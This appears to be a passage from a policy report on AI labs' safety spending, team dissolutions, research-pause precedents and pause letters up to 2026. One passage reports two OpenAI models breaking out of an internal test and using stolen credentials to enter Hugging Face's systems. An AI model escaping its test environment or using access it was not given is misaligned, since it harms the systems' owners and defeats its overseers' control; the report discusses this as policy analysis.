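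Anthropic's rule is to count compute as capability work if it advances safety and capability equally. Dean and Larsen would be stricter and count anything that improves capabilities, even if it also helps safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to over-count capabilities, because under-counting would leave companies a loophole. They admit that the boundary is too fuzzy to classify everything perfectly. The strict rules make sense for limiting capabilities research, but they understate how much a lab does for safety, since some of the most useful safety work also makes models more capable.

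### Published papers

Papers are the easiest measure to count, and estimates of safety's share run from 2% to 20%. The lowest comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research group at Georgetown University, which trained a model to recognise safety-related articles in a very large academic database, using a deliberately broad definition. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* puts the total at about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, or roughly 2% of all AI research. The number of safety articles published each year grew by 312% over that period, but the rest of AI research grew too. An earlier ETO count, covered in 2024 by Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*, found that safety made up 5% of AI research by American authors and 1% by Chinese authors between 2017 and 2021.

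More recent counts cover selective conferences, where much of the leading research appears. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a LessWrong post, used a language model to classify papers accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences from their titles and abstracts. It found nine safety papers in 2019 and 999 in 2026, with one of the three conferences still to come that year. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) applied a similar method to 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including three devoted to ethics, and found that safety's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. These results are compatible with ETO's 2%, because ETO's data stop in 2023 and cover far more than the top conferences.

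*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) gives the highest estimate, but it covers only papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. In it, 255 of 1,272 corporate papers (20%) dealt with safety and reliability, compared with 438 of 3,140 academic papers (14%).

| Source | Papers covered | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|
| ETO | AI research with English abstracts, 2018–2023 | about 2% |
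| Silva | Ten conferences, 2025 | 6.4% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Two conferences, 2026 | 8.3% |
| *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* | Academic papers on generative AI, January 2020–March 2025 | 14% |
| *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* | Corporate papers on generative AI, January 2020–March 2025 | 20% |

The last row, in which companies look more devoted to safety than universities, probably overstates the companies' commitment. A lab has good commercial reasons to keep its best capabilities research secret and to publish its safety research, so the share of its papers on safety is likely to exceed the share of its effort. The corporate papers also concentrate on testing and alignment, which a company needs to sell a usable product. Work on policy and on risks after release has consistently been a low priority.

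For *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (2024), Nur Ahmed and colleagues searched more than six million articles for research on the ethical, social and legal sides of AI. Most AI companies had published little or none, and the leading ones produced far less of it than of conventional AI research. The researchers also traced 32 million patent citations and found that corporate patents rarely drew on responsible-AI research. A company that studies how to make a chatbot obey instructions but ignores what the chatbot does to people's jobs can easily do well on a count of safety research and badly on this one.

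Ethics and safety research may also be growing at different speeds. Silva finds that safety overtook ethics at the ten conferences, whereas *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) found them almost level, with 2,874 papers purely on safety, 2,959 purely on ethics and 609 that mixed the two. That count relied on keywords, so a paper's classification depended largely on its vocabulary. Silva argues that the rise of safety has drawn attention away from harm to Black people in particular, and reports that only eight of 2,182 safety papers mention race. That number is low partly because Silva's study defines discrimination as an ethics topic and assigns each paper to one field, so a paper mainly about racial bias could not count as safety. Still, the finding supports the worry that a lab could greatly expand its safety research and do nothing about bias.

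None of these counts measures a lab's budget, and labs account for less of the recent growth than one might expect. The LessWrong post linked only 150 of 954 safety papers from 2026 to any of the safety organisations, labs or funders it tracked. University researchers with no such ties may have written most of the rest.

### Staff, compute and money

Public headcounts of people working on AI safety are rough. Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worldwide worked full-time on preventing catastrophes from AI, about 600 of them in technical research. Most figures for staff inside the labs come from former employees. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people at the company working on the long-term safety of highly capable AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. OpenAI might have counted differently, since people who filter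 harmful requests or test new releases also work on safety.

The best compute figure comes from Anthropic. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the compute the company used for AI research went to safety, and the share was 12% for research carried out by AI itself, the Reuters reporter Soni writes in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because of its rule about mixed work. But it chose the week and classified the work itself, and one week may not be typical of a year in which large training runs start and stop. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it expects its numbers would shift if the labs agreed to pace development together.

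As it prepared to sell shares to the public, Anthropic drafted an S-1, the document American companies must first file to tell investors about their finances and risks. Reuters reviewed a draft in September, and The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that it did not include spending on safety research. In the draft, Anthropic acknowledged that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers, and that the returns on safety investments are unclear.

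Anthropic's public S-1 of 26 October gives an idea of scale. The company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. If half of that spending went to research, and the 6% from July held for all six months, safety research would have used about $270 million of compute, or 1.6% of revenue. The share for research is a guess, and the estimate leaves out salaries, which may be the larger cost. Outsiders can't make a much better estimate from the published numbers.

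In its S-1 filing, Anthropic also has to persuade investors that safety won't cost them too much. The newsletter Tech Trenches points out that the filing's risk factors include safety measures, which could slow Anthropic's gains in capability and reduce its revenue. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, the S-1 may be a poor guide to what Anthropic would do in an emergency.

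### What became of the teams

Google's Ethical AI group was once probably the best-known ethics team in the industry. In late 2020, managers told one of its leaders, Timnit Gebru, to withdraw a paper on the harms of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it. She set conditions for staying, and the company ended her employment. Google called this a resignation, but Gebru said she was fired. In February 2021, Google fired the group's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, saying that she had moved confidential files outside the company. That May, Google announced plans to double its AI ethics research staff to 200. Its commitment was growing by headcount, but anyone who joined knew that two people who had criticised the company's technology had lost their jobs.

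The sole job of Microsoft's ethics and society team was to help product designers apply the company's principles. According to the newsletter Platformer, the team had about 30 members in 2020 and about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. Microsoft laid off the rest in March 2023, while it was rushing to put OpenAI's models into its products. It kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the rules, and a year later it had more people working on responsible AI than before the layoffs. It reported a total of more than 400, over half of them full-time.

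OpenAI made the most specific promise. In July 2023 it set up a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the alignment researcher Jan Leike, and gave it four years to find out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" to this work over those four years.

The promise covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had in 2023, and the company's total was growing fast. If the total tripled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be about 2% of what the company had two years later. The team seems to have received less than even that. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips and that the team never got close to 20%. Sutskever and Leike left that month and OpenAI dissolved the team,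 less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote publicly that his team had struggled for compute, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

OpenAI has continued to create and disband such groups. In October 2024 it closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AI as capable as people. A smaller group called Mission Alignment lasted from September 2024 to February 2026. Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and sent most of its members to work on generative AI products. In February 2026 a former employee of Elon Musk's xAI told The Verge that safety was a "dead org" there. Musk replied that safety was everyone's job.

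There is a reasonable case for breaking up a central team, since specialists who sit with product engineers hear about problems early, while a separate department may find out only when the product is nearly finished. OpenAI and Meta both said their staff would continue similar work elsewhere in the company. Whether that helps depends on who can delay a release. An engineer whose manager is responsible for shipping the product will find it harder to argue for a delay than someone who reports to a head of safety with direct access to the chief executive.

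### Authority as well as money

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. Their companies had published principles, but the workers had little power to make anyone follow them. Teams scheduled their work around product launches, and anyone who raised an ethical problem could easily seem to be holding up a launch. Companies also rewarded teams for hitting numerical targets, and harms such as a loss of dignity are hard to quantify.

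Frequent reorganisations made ethics work even harder. Ethics workers relied on persuasion, so they needed to know which engineers would listen and how each product worked, and they had to learn this again whenever management reshuffled the teams. Many also had to decide whether an objection was worth the risk to their careers, and the interviews suggested that people from marginalised groups had the most to lose.

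Interviews cannot show how common these experiences are, and people with bad experiences may be more eager to talk. The study also predates most of the growth in labs' safety teams. But its findings fit the Google and Microsoft cases well, and they suggest that a bigger budget would have solved only part of the problem. The Superalignment team had a famous leader, a public promise and a large budget on paper, but it still depended on other managers to give it the chips.

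### The staff transfers of 2026

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in August 2026. By the end of November, dozens more technical staff had moved and more than 100 others were on their way. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the latest group includes some of the company's senior technical team leaders, and that their new projects cover alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. If nobody moved twice, the transfers come to at least 270 people, or about 5% of Anthropic's staff, which Mowshowitz, citing the S-1, puts at roughly 5,300.

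This is a large shift for a few months, and it looks like a real sacrifice, because the people who left reinforcement learning and pretraining would have built the next model. It is less clear how much of their new work counts as safety. Reliability work keeps the service running for paying customers. Better security protects the public from misuse of a stolen model, but it also protects the company's most valuable property. Amodei says that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which suggests that some of this work was overdue. Of the areas Anthropic says it moved people to, only privacy is a traditional concern of AI ethics.

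Nothing quite comparable is public for the other labs. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September to do safety and security work, so some of its researchers presumably changed tasks, but it does not appear to have said how many. Members of Google DeepMind's main alignment team wrote in 2024 that the team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. Those figures are hard to interpret without knowing how fast the rest of the company grew. Meta and xAI do not seem to have published any figures on transfers. Anthropic may therefore be doing much more than its rivals, or may only be disclosing more.

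### One third of the research budget

The best-known benchmark comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a May 2024 article in *Science* by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 other researchers. They called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. That research would include making models honest, understanding how they work inside, and testing them for dangerous abilities.

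Anthropic's 6% is a share of one week's research compute, not of a budget, so it is only roughly comparable to this target. If the company kept its total research compute fixed, it would have to raise safety's share to about five and a half times its current level to reach a third. If it kept capabilities compute fixed and only added safety compute, it would need nearly eight times as much safety compute as it uses now. Of every 100 units of research compute, 94 now go to capabilities and 6 to safety, and safety would need 47 to make up a third of the new total of 141. Both approaches would meet the target, but only the first would slow capabilities research.

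Opponents of a quota expect companies to meet it by relabelling other work as safety, including work like the 2017 training method and perhaps half of ordinary product testing. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes setting a minimum share of compute for safety and making companies publish all the resulting code and findings, with limited exceptions. The idea is clever because a company that hid capabilities research in its safety share would be giving it to competitors, so auditors would not have to decide what counts as safety. The exceptions would need care, since some safety research, such as testing whether a model can help make biological weapons, is dangerous to publish.

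A quota also measures resources rather than results, so a lab could spend a third of its budget on poor research. Good safety researchers are scarce, and tripling the money in a year might mostly raise their salaries. This is a strong reason to phase a quota in but a weaker reason to stay near 6%, because OpenAI was short of chips for people it had already hired. AI agents also make it easier to turn compute into research, although METR found that they are still poor at work that requires judgment.

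The right share also depends on the company. A third would be far too much for a firm that makes a modest writing tool, and might be too little for one whose next model could help to build a pathogen. The *Science* article addressed its demand to major companies, which meets part of this objection, and regulators could raise the requirement as models pass capability thresholds. Bengio and his co-authors chose the number by judgment rather than deriving it from a model of risk, and a quarter or a half would have been about as easy to defend. But a third is far more than any lab has shown it spends, so the case for moving towards it does not depend on the exact figure.

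## Past calls for a moratorium on AI

Pausing capabilities research could help safety work catch up, as could giving it a larger share of the budget. Campaigners have called for a pause in various forms since 2023, often adding that scientists have stopped dangerous work before. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) gives human cloning, heritable genetic modification and gain-of-function research as examples. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), the institute adds the 1975 conference on recombinant DNA at Asilomar in California.

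### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by splicing DNA from one species into DNA from another. They planned to copy this DNA inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Some feared that a laboratory strain carrying genes from a tumour virus or genes for antibiotic resistance would infect a researcher and spread.

The first pause was one laboratory's own decision. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, suspended his group's work in late 1971, and in 1972 his student Janet Mertz sterilised her recombinant molecules instead of putting them into bacteria. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts how this allowed Stanley Cohen, who worked down the hallway from Berg, and Herbert Boyer to clone genes first and become the technology's legal inventors. Francis Black of Yale argued against such caution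 at a safety meeting in January 1973, saying that even five or ten deaths might be acceptable for the sake of the lives that cancer research could save.

Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The eleven signatories, who included Cohen, admitted that they were judging potential risks, since there was little experimental evidence of danger. They wanted the deferral to last until someone had evaluated the hazards or found ways to contain them, and they asked for an international meeting early the next year. In the DNA Learning Center interview *The moratorium letter regarding risky experiments,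 Paul Berg*, Berg objected to the word "moratorium" because the letter had singled out only certain experiments.

Many scientists protested the halt in recombinant DNA experiments, but everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The full halt lasted seven months, until February 1975, when about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, with lawyers and 16 journalists present, and agreed, though not unanimously, to resume under strict rules. In July 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines that assigned each experiment a level of containment, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and showers on exit. For riskier work, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Congress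 passed no law, but the NIH funded the vast majority of the work and could withdraw funding from anyone who ignored the rules.

The danger from recombinant DNA turned out to be minimal. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, counts hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. An accelerationist can fairly say that eminent experts stopped useful work over a hazard that did not exist. Berg answers that the pause earned the public's trust and helped scientists avoid restrictive laws. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Taking responsibility* criticizes this outcome, arguing that Asilomar secured scientists' freedom to govern themselves in the short run but led to distrust later. The same objection applies to AI companies that write their own safety frameworks.

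### Dangerous viruses and edited babies

In 2011 two teams announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. This was gain-of-function research, which here means experiments that could make a virus deadlier or easier to catch. Flu researchers responded in January 2012 with a voluntary pause, which they planned for 60 days but kept up for a year. Their pause repeated the example of the 1974 letter eleven years before the AI pause letter, although Rogers (2023) presents the AI letter as the first repetition in half a century.

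In October 2014, the United States government stopped new federal funding for experiments that might make influenza or the SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked researchers with existing grants to stop voluntarily. It did so after its own laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu and found forgotten vials of smallpox. The NIH identified 21 affected projects and later let about ten of them continue. The order did not cover privately funded work or work in other countries. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government set up a panel to review such proposals one at a time. By 2021 the panel had reviewed only three. The argument over the research continued, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to federal funding for it.

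The call for a moratorium on heritable genome editing came after the harm had been done. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries, among them Berg and the gene-editing pioneers Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, published the call in *Nature*. They wanted every country to promise that for perhaps five years it would not allow anyone to make genetically modified children. After that, a country could go ahead if it gave public notice, took part in international discussion and found broad agreement at home. Laboratory research on embryos would continue throughout.

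Governments never signed such a promise, but dozens of countries already banned heritable editing under their own laws, and a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison. The major scientific bodies that have since examined the question have also said that heritable editing is not yet acceptable. The norm has mostly held without a formal moratorium, probably because few doctors wanted to try such editing and most national regulators would have punished anyone who did.

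### What AI shares with these cases

| | Recombinant DNA (1974) | Gain-of-function (2014) | Heritable editing (2019) | Frontier AI (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | A small field of academic laboratories | About 20 federally funded projects | Any skilled laboratory with access to embryos | A few very large companies |
| Visibility | Scientists publish their results | Grant records describe the work | A secret pregnancy is possible | Training sites are huge, but research on algorithms is easy to hide |
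| Commercial value at the time | Promising, with no products | Almost none | Small | Enormous |
| Who could enforce a stop | Research funders | The government, as funder | National medical regulators | Governments, through new rules or control of chips |
| When it would end | After a meeting within a year | After a review and a new policy | After about five years, country by country | No agreed test |

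AI does well on the first two rows. The statistician William Fithian told Nautilus that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months and more than 100,000 chips, on a site larger than Central Park. It would be hard to hide that by pretending to use the chips for something else. Training may become easier to hide if better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with far fewer chips.

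The big difference between the 1974 pause in gene splicing and a pause in AI is money. Gene splicing had already attracted some commercial interest. A few weeks before Berg's letter appeared, a *New York Times* article about bacteria that might one day make insulin prompted Stanford's licensing manager to contact Cohen and Berg about commercial uses. But nobody had a product to sell, and a biologist who waited seven months lost some time and perhaps a prize. Anthropic earns billions of dollars from models that its competitors are trying to surpass. Berg doubted that the Asilomar approach would work again in disputes full of economic self-interest.

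The difference in funding matters almost as much. In 1976 and 2014, a public funder could stop work by withholding grants, without proving that anyone had broken a law. Private investors and customers fund frontier AI, so officials have no grants to withhold, though they have other powers and have since used some of them on AI models. Deciding when to end a pause is harder still. Biologists could test whether a weakened bacterium survived outside the laboratory, but there is no accepted test for whether a model more capable than its testers is safe.

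### The pause letter of March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. In a letter dated 22 March, the Future of Life Institute called on all labs to immediately pause the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange the pause quickly. Other AI research and the use of models already on the market could continue.

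The institute's staff had consulted the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell on the text, and both signed it. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 early signatories, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. Later totals disagree. The institute now shows 31,810 signatures, but researchers who studied the letter that spring reported more than 50,000. False names added by pranksters in the first days may help explain the difference.

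The demand set a minimum length of six months for the pause, but it was vague about which systems the pause covered, and its purpose was unrealistic. Nobody could know before training whether a system would be more powerful than GPT-4, so the institute suggested a limit on training compute as a stand-in. Labs and outside experts were to spend the six months writing safety rules that would make any system following them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Within days, the institute conceded that the coordination it wanted would take longer than six months. If the labs had paused from March to September, they would almost certainly have resumed without meeting that standard.

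For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec, then students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, emailed 143 early signatories of the letter and received 37 contributions, 21 of them interviews. Almost none of the respondents had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter warn about. One of them, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, said he "disagreed with almost every line". But the respondents shared the belief that companies were releasing powerful AI too fast. Some wanted to give cautious developers an excuse to slow down, while others hoped to push regulators to act or to get the public to pay attention.

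The study is small and not peer reviewed, and the people who answered may differ from the roughly three-quarters who didn't. Still, it is a good reason not to treat the signatures as votes for a moratorium. In their summary for Communications of the ACM, the two students report that every expert they spoke to worried about how fast AI would displace jobs, a concern more typical of the ethics community than of the institute that wrote the letter.

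### The critics of 2023

The letter's first reference is to *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the 2021 paper at the centre of Timnit Gebru's dispute with Google. Gebru and her listed co-authors, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, replied at the end of March 2023 that the letter had misdirected attention. They considered talk of powerful digital minds to be hype that made the companies' products look more impressive. They argued that the harms that mattered were already happening: companies exploited workers and took people's data, synthetic media spread, and power became concentrated in a few hands. They wanted laws that would make companies document their training data, label synthetic media and answer for what their systems do.

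The institute responded that it also cared about discrimination, job losses and concentrated power, and that people could work on both. This was partly fair, since the letter had asked for liability, audits and watermarks on synthetic media. But its central demand would not have helped anyone harmed by a model already in use, and Gebru and her co-authors were right that this demand got nearly all the attention.

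Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, a founder of Google's deep-learning team, argued against a pause in an online discussion that April, saying it would delay large benefits to prevent speculative harms. Ng had already written that only governments could stop every team from building larger language models. He thought that if governments paused a technology they did not understand, they would harm competition and set a terrible precedent. LeCun accepted regulation of products but not of research and development. He thought human-level AI was still far away, and that people could not work out how to make it safe before they had any idea how to build it.

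LeCun's argument was strong in 2023, and Amodei has since said something similar, that a pause made little sense then. But the line between products and research looks much weaker now. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes how two OpenAI models broke out of an internal test in July 2026 and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of the two was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so rules that applied only to products would not have covered it.

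### What the letter changed

No lab paused because of the letter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that his company was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, but also that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4. Musk, who signed the letter, had registered a new AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the letter's date. His critics concluded that he wanted time to catch up, although xAI would have had to obey the same limit and so had little to gain from six months.

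The letter had a visible effect on public debate. In April 2023 the European Parliament's leading negotiators on the AI Act cited it when they asked world leaders to hold a summit on AI. The following month Altman testified before a Senate committee in favour of licensing the most powerful models. The Bletchley Park summit followed in November. Nobody can say how much of this the letter caused, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 would have drawn politicians' attention without it. Many signatories had signed in order to be heard, and by that standard the letter did fairly well.

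### Shut it all down

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to study the dangers of superhuman AI, refused to sign the letter because it asked for too little. In *Time* on 29 March 2023, he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down all large clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold, and set a limit on training compute that would fall as algorithms improved. He wrote that they should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

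Yudkowsky's moratorium would end when people knew how to make superhuman AI safe, which he thought could easily take 30 years. Most critics objected to the use of airstrikes to enforce it. He answered that he was describing how states enforce a treaty, not inviting anyone to commit violence. His proposal was at least consistent with his beliefs, because a six-month delay would achieve almost nothing if building superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Its weakness is that nearly every powerful state would have to share that belief, or fear the states that do. No government took up the proposal, though the bill by Sanders and Casar has a similar aim for the United States.

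### One sentence in May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence, 22-word statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Signatories did not have to support a pause, a law or any other measure. More than 350 people signed at first, including Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely about the risks.

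Critics asked why people who believed this kept building the technology. Some suspected the companies of advertising their power, or of inviting regulation that smaller competitors could not afford. Critics could not judge the companies' motives from the statement, because a lab could sign it without changing anything. The statement did make the worry respectable, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address that September.

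The two texts appeared about ten weeks apart, too short a time for anyone to have learned much about the risk. All three lab leaders who had not signed the letter signed the statement, so they probably objected more to the demand for a pause than to the warning.

### Campaigners in the street

In 2023 Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI, which campaigns for an international treaty to stop the training of the most powerful general-purpose systems until developers can build them safely and under democratic control. The group has held small protests in several countries, often timed to coincide with AI summits. In August 2025 it organised a letter in which 60 British politicians accused Google DeepMind of breaking a safety commitment by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before publishing details of its testing.

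A group called Stop AI wants a permanent ban rather than a moratorium, and has blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. In September 2025 protesters went on hunger strike outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Michaël Trazzi, who sat outside DeepMind in London, asked only that Hassabis promise to stop releasing frontier models if the other big companies did the same. DeepMind did not make the promise. Doing so would have put DeepMind at little disadvantage, since the promise would have taken effect only if the other companies agreed, but campaigners could then have held Hassabis to it.

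### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute launched its next major appeal on 22 October 2025, this time without a fixed end date. Signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Labs could therefore keep training stronger models, as long as they stopped short of superintelligence.

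The unusually broad list of supporters included Bengio, Hinton and Russell, as well as the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, the Democratic former national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Prince Harry. The chief executives of the largest labs did not sign. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* counted more than 1,000 experts and public figures early on, and by 2026 the institute listed 134,015 signatures.

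Supporters disagreed about what they had signed. A scientist writing in Asia Times called it an unequivocal demand for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause proposed in 2023. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The text supports either reading, depending on how likely one thinks scientific consensus and strong public support are. No institution has the job of declaring a consensus, and the signatories did not say how much public support would count as strong. Researchers such as Hinton and LeCun still disagree about whether the danger is real, so consensus might never come, and the prohibition would then be permanent.

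The boundary is also harder to enforce than the one in the pause letter. An official can count the chips used in a training run, but developers may not learn whether a model exceeds all humans at most cognitive tasks until they have built it. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, called such statements counterproductive because nobody could turn them into policy. The labs continued as before, and no government adopted the prohibition.

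### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that capabilities might soon grow faster than anyone could understand or control, as AI took over more AI research. They wrote that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacked the means to coordinate a slowdown. They asked only that the U.S. government support an international effort to develop the tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

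The signatories did not ask anyone to stop, so the letter did not need an end date. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the advocacy group AI Policy Network, told Nolan that those he had spoken to "don't want a pause" but want the option of one, with a third party to help if the time comes to pause.

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, preserves the list from launch day: 1,134 signatories, of whom 867 gave their names and 267 did not. Nearly a quarter therefore stayed anonymous, although Amodei had signed and the request was mild. Others who signed were OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter as companies.

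Support varied a lot from one company to another. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reproduces a count from the evening of the launch:

| Company | Signatories | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The staff totals come from LinkedIn, and the organisers seem to have focused on senior people, so the shares are weak evidence of what the average employee thinks. Musk's xAI was conspicuously absent.

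Mowshowitz considers the letter masterfully worded and attributes its many signatures to three choices. It separates preparing to slow down from actually doing so, uses the word "pacing", which has less history than "pause", and leaves the worst dangers unnamed. Ball, who has since become OpenAI's head of strategic futures, signed the letter. He wrote that he did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but that failing to plan for it would be negligent.

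Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague and co-author, disliked the same wording. He compared the letter's opening, which promises a better future that "is not guaranteed", to engineers praising a bridge's effect on commuting times while they disagree about whether it will collapse. He also complained that most readers would take "emerging risks" to mean models that break out of their test environments, while some of the signatories meant machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase is ambiguous but thinks the ambiguity was necessary. However, it could let a government build tools to deal with the milder danger and claim to have done what the signatories asked.

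The premise that the world lacks the tools to slow AI development is also open to question. Within about a week, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that supports pacing, argued that the U.S. government could already make American companies slow down with "essentially no further preparation", though preparation would make it cheaper and more effective. Events earlier that summer partly support this. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. However, the suspension stopped access to finished models, which is easier to check than a halt in training, and it applied to only one country's companies. The signatories' case is strongest for an international slowdown, where the United States and China would each need proof that the other had slowed.

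The letter had more visible effects inside the labs than the 2023 letter, though they can't be separated from the effects of the Hugging Face attack. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development. Pachocki wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports. Amodei's first essay on pacing and OpenAI's longer training pause came later that month.

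Governments were less receptive. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that Beijing dismissed the September calls as "fearmongering" from a Cold War playbook, while President Trump said he wanted to keep America's lead over China. The request to Washington had been modest enough for two leading labs to endorse, but it depended on politicians wanting to use the tools.

Calls for a fixed pause continued in early October 2026, when more than two dozen researchers, including Fithian, proposed stopping the training of new frontier models for about ten years. Nautilus describes how factories would switch to making chips that can run existing models but are of little practical use for training new ones. The researchers assume that both the United States and China want the pause and will keep to it only while each can verify that the other is complying.

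## What researchers, lab staff and the public say about speed

People who sign an open letter already agree with it, so a long list of signatures is little evidence of what the rest of the field thinks. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers across the field since 2016. In its two latest surveys, they were split almost evenly over whether AI should advance faster or slower.

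### AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, about 15% of those contacted. Each person saw only some of the questions, and 675 answered the one about speed (*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*). These respondents said how fast AI would have to advance worldwide over the following five years for them to "feel most optimistic for humanity's future", assuming that any change in speed would affect all projects equally.

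AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The table compares the two surveys. Its 2024 figures come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio.

| Preferred speed | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% | 9% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% | about 25% |
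| Current speed | 27% | 29% |
| Somewhat or much faster | 38% | 34% |

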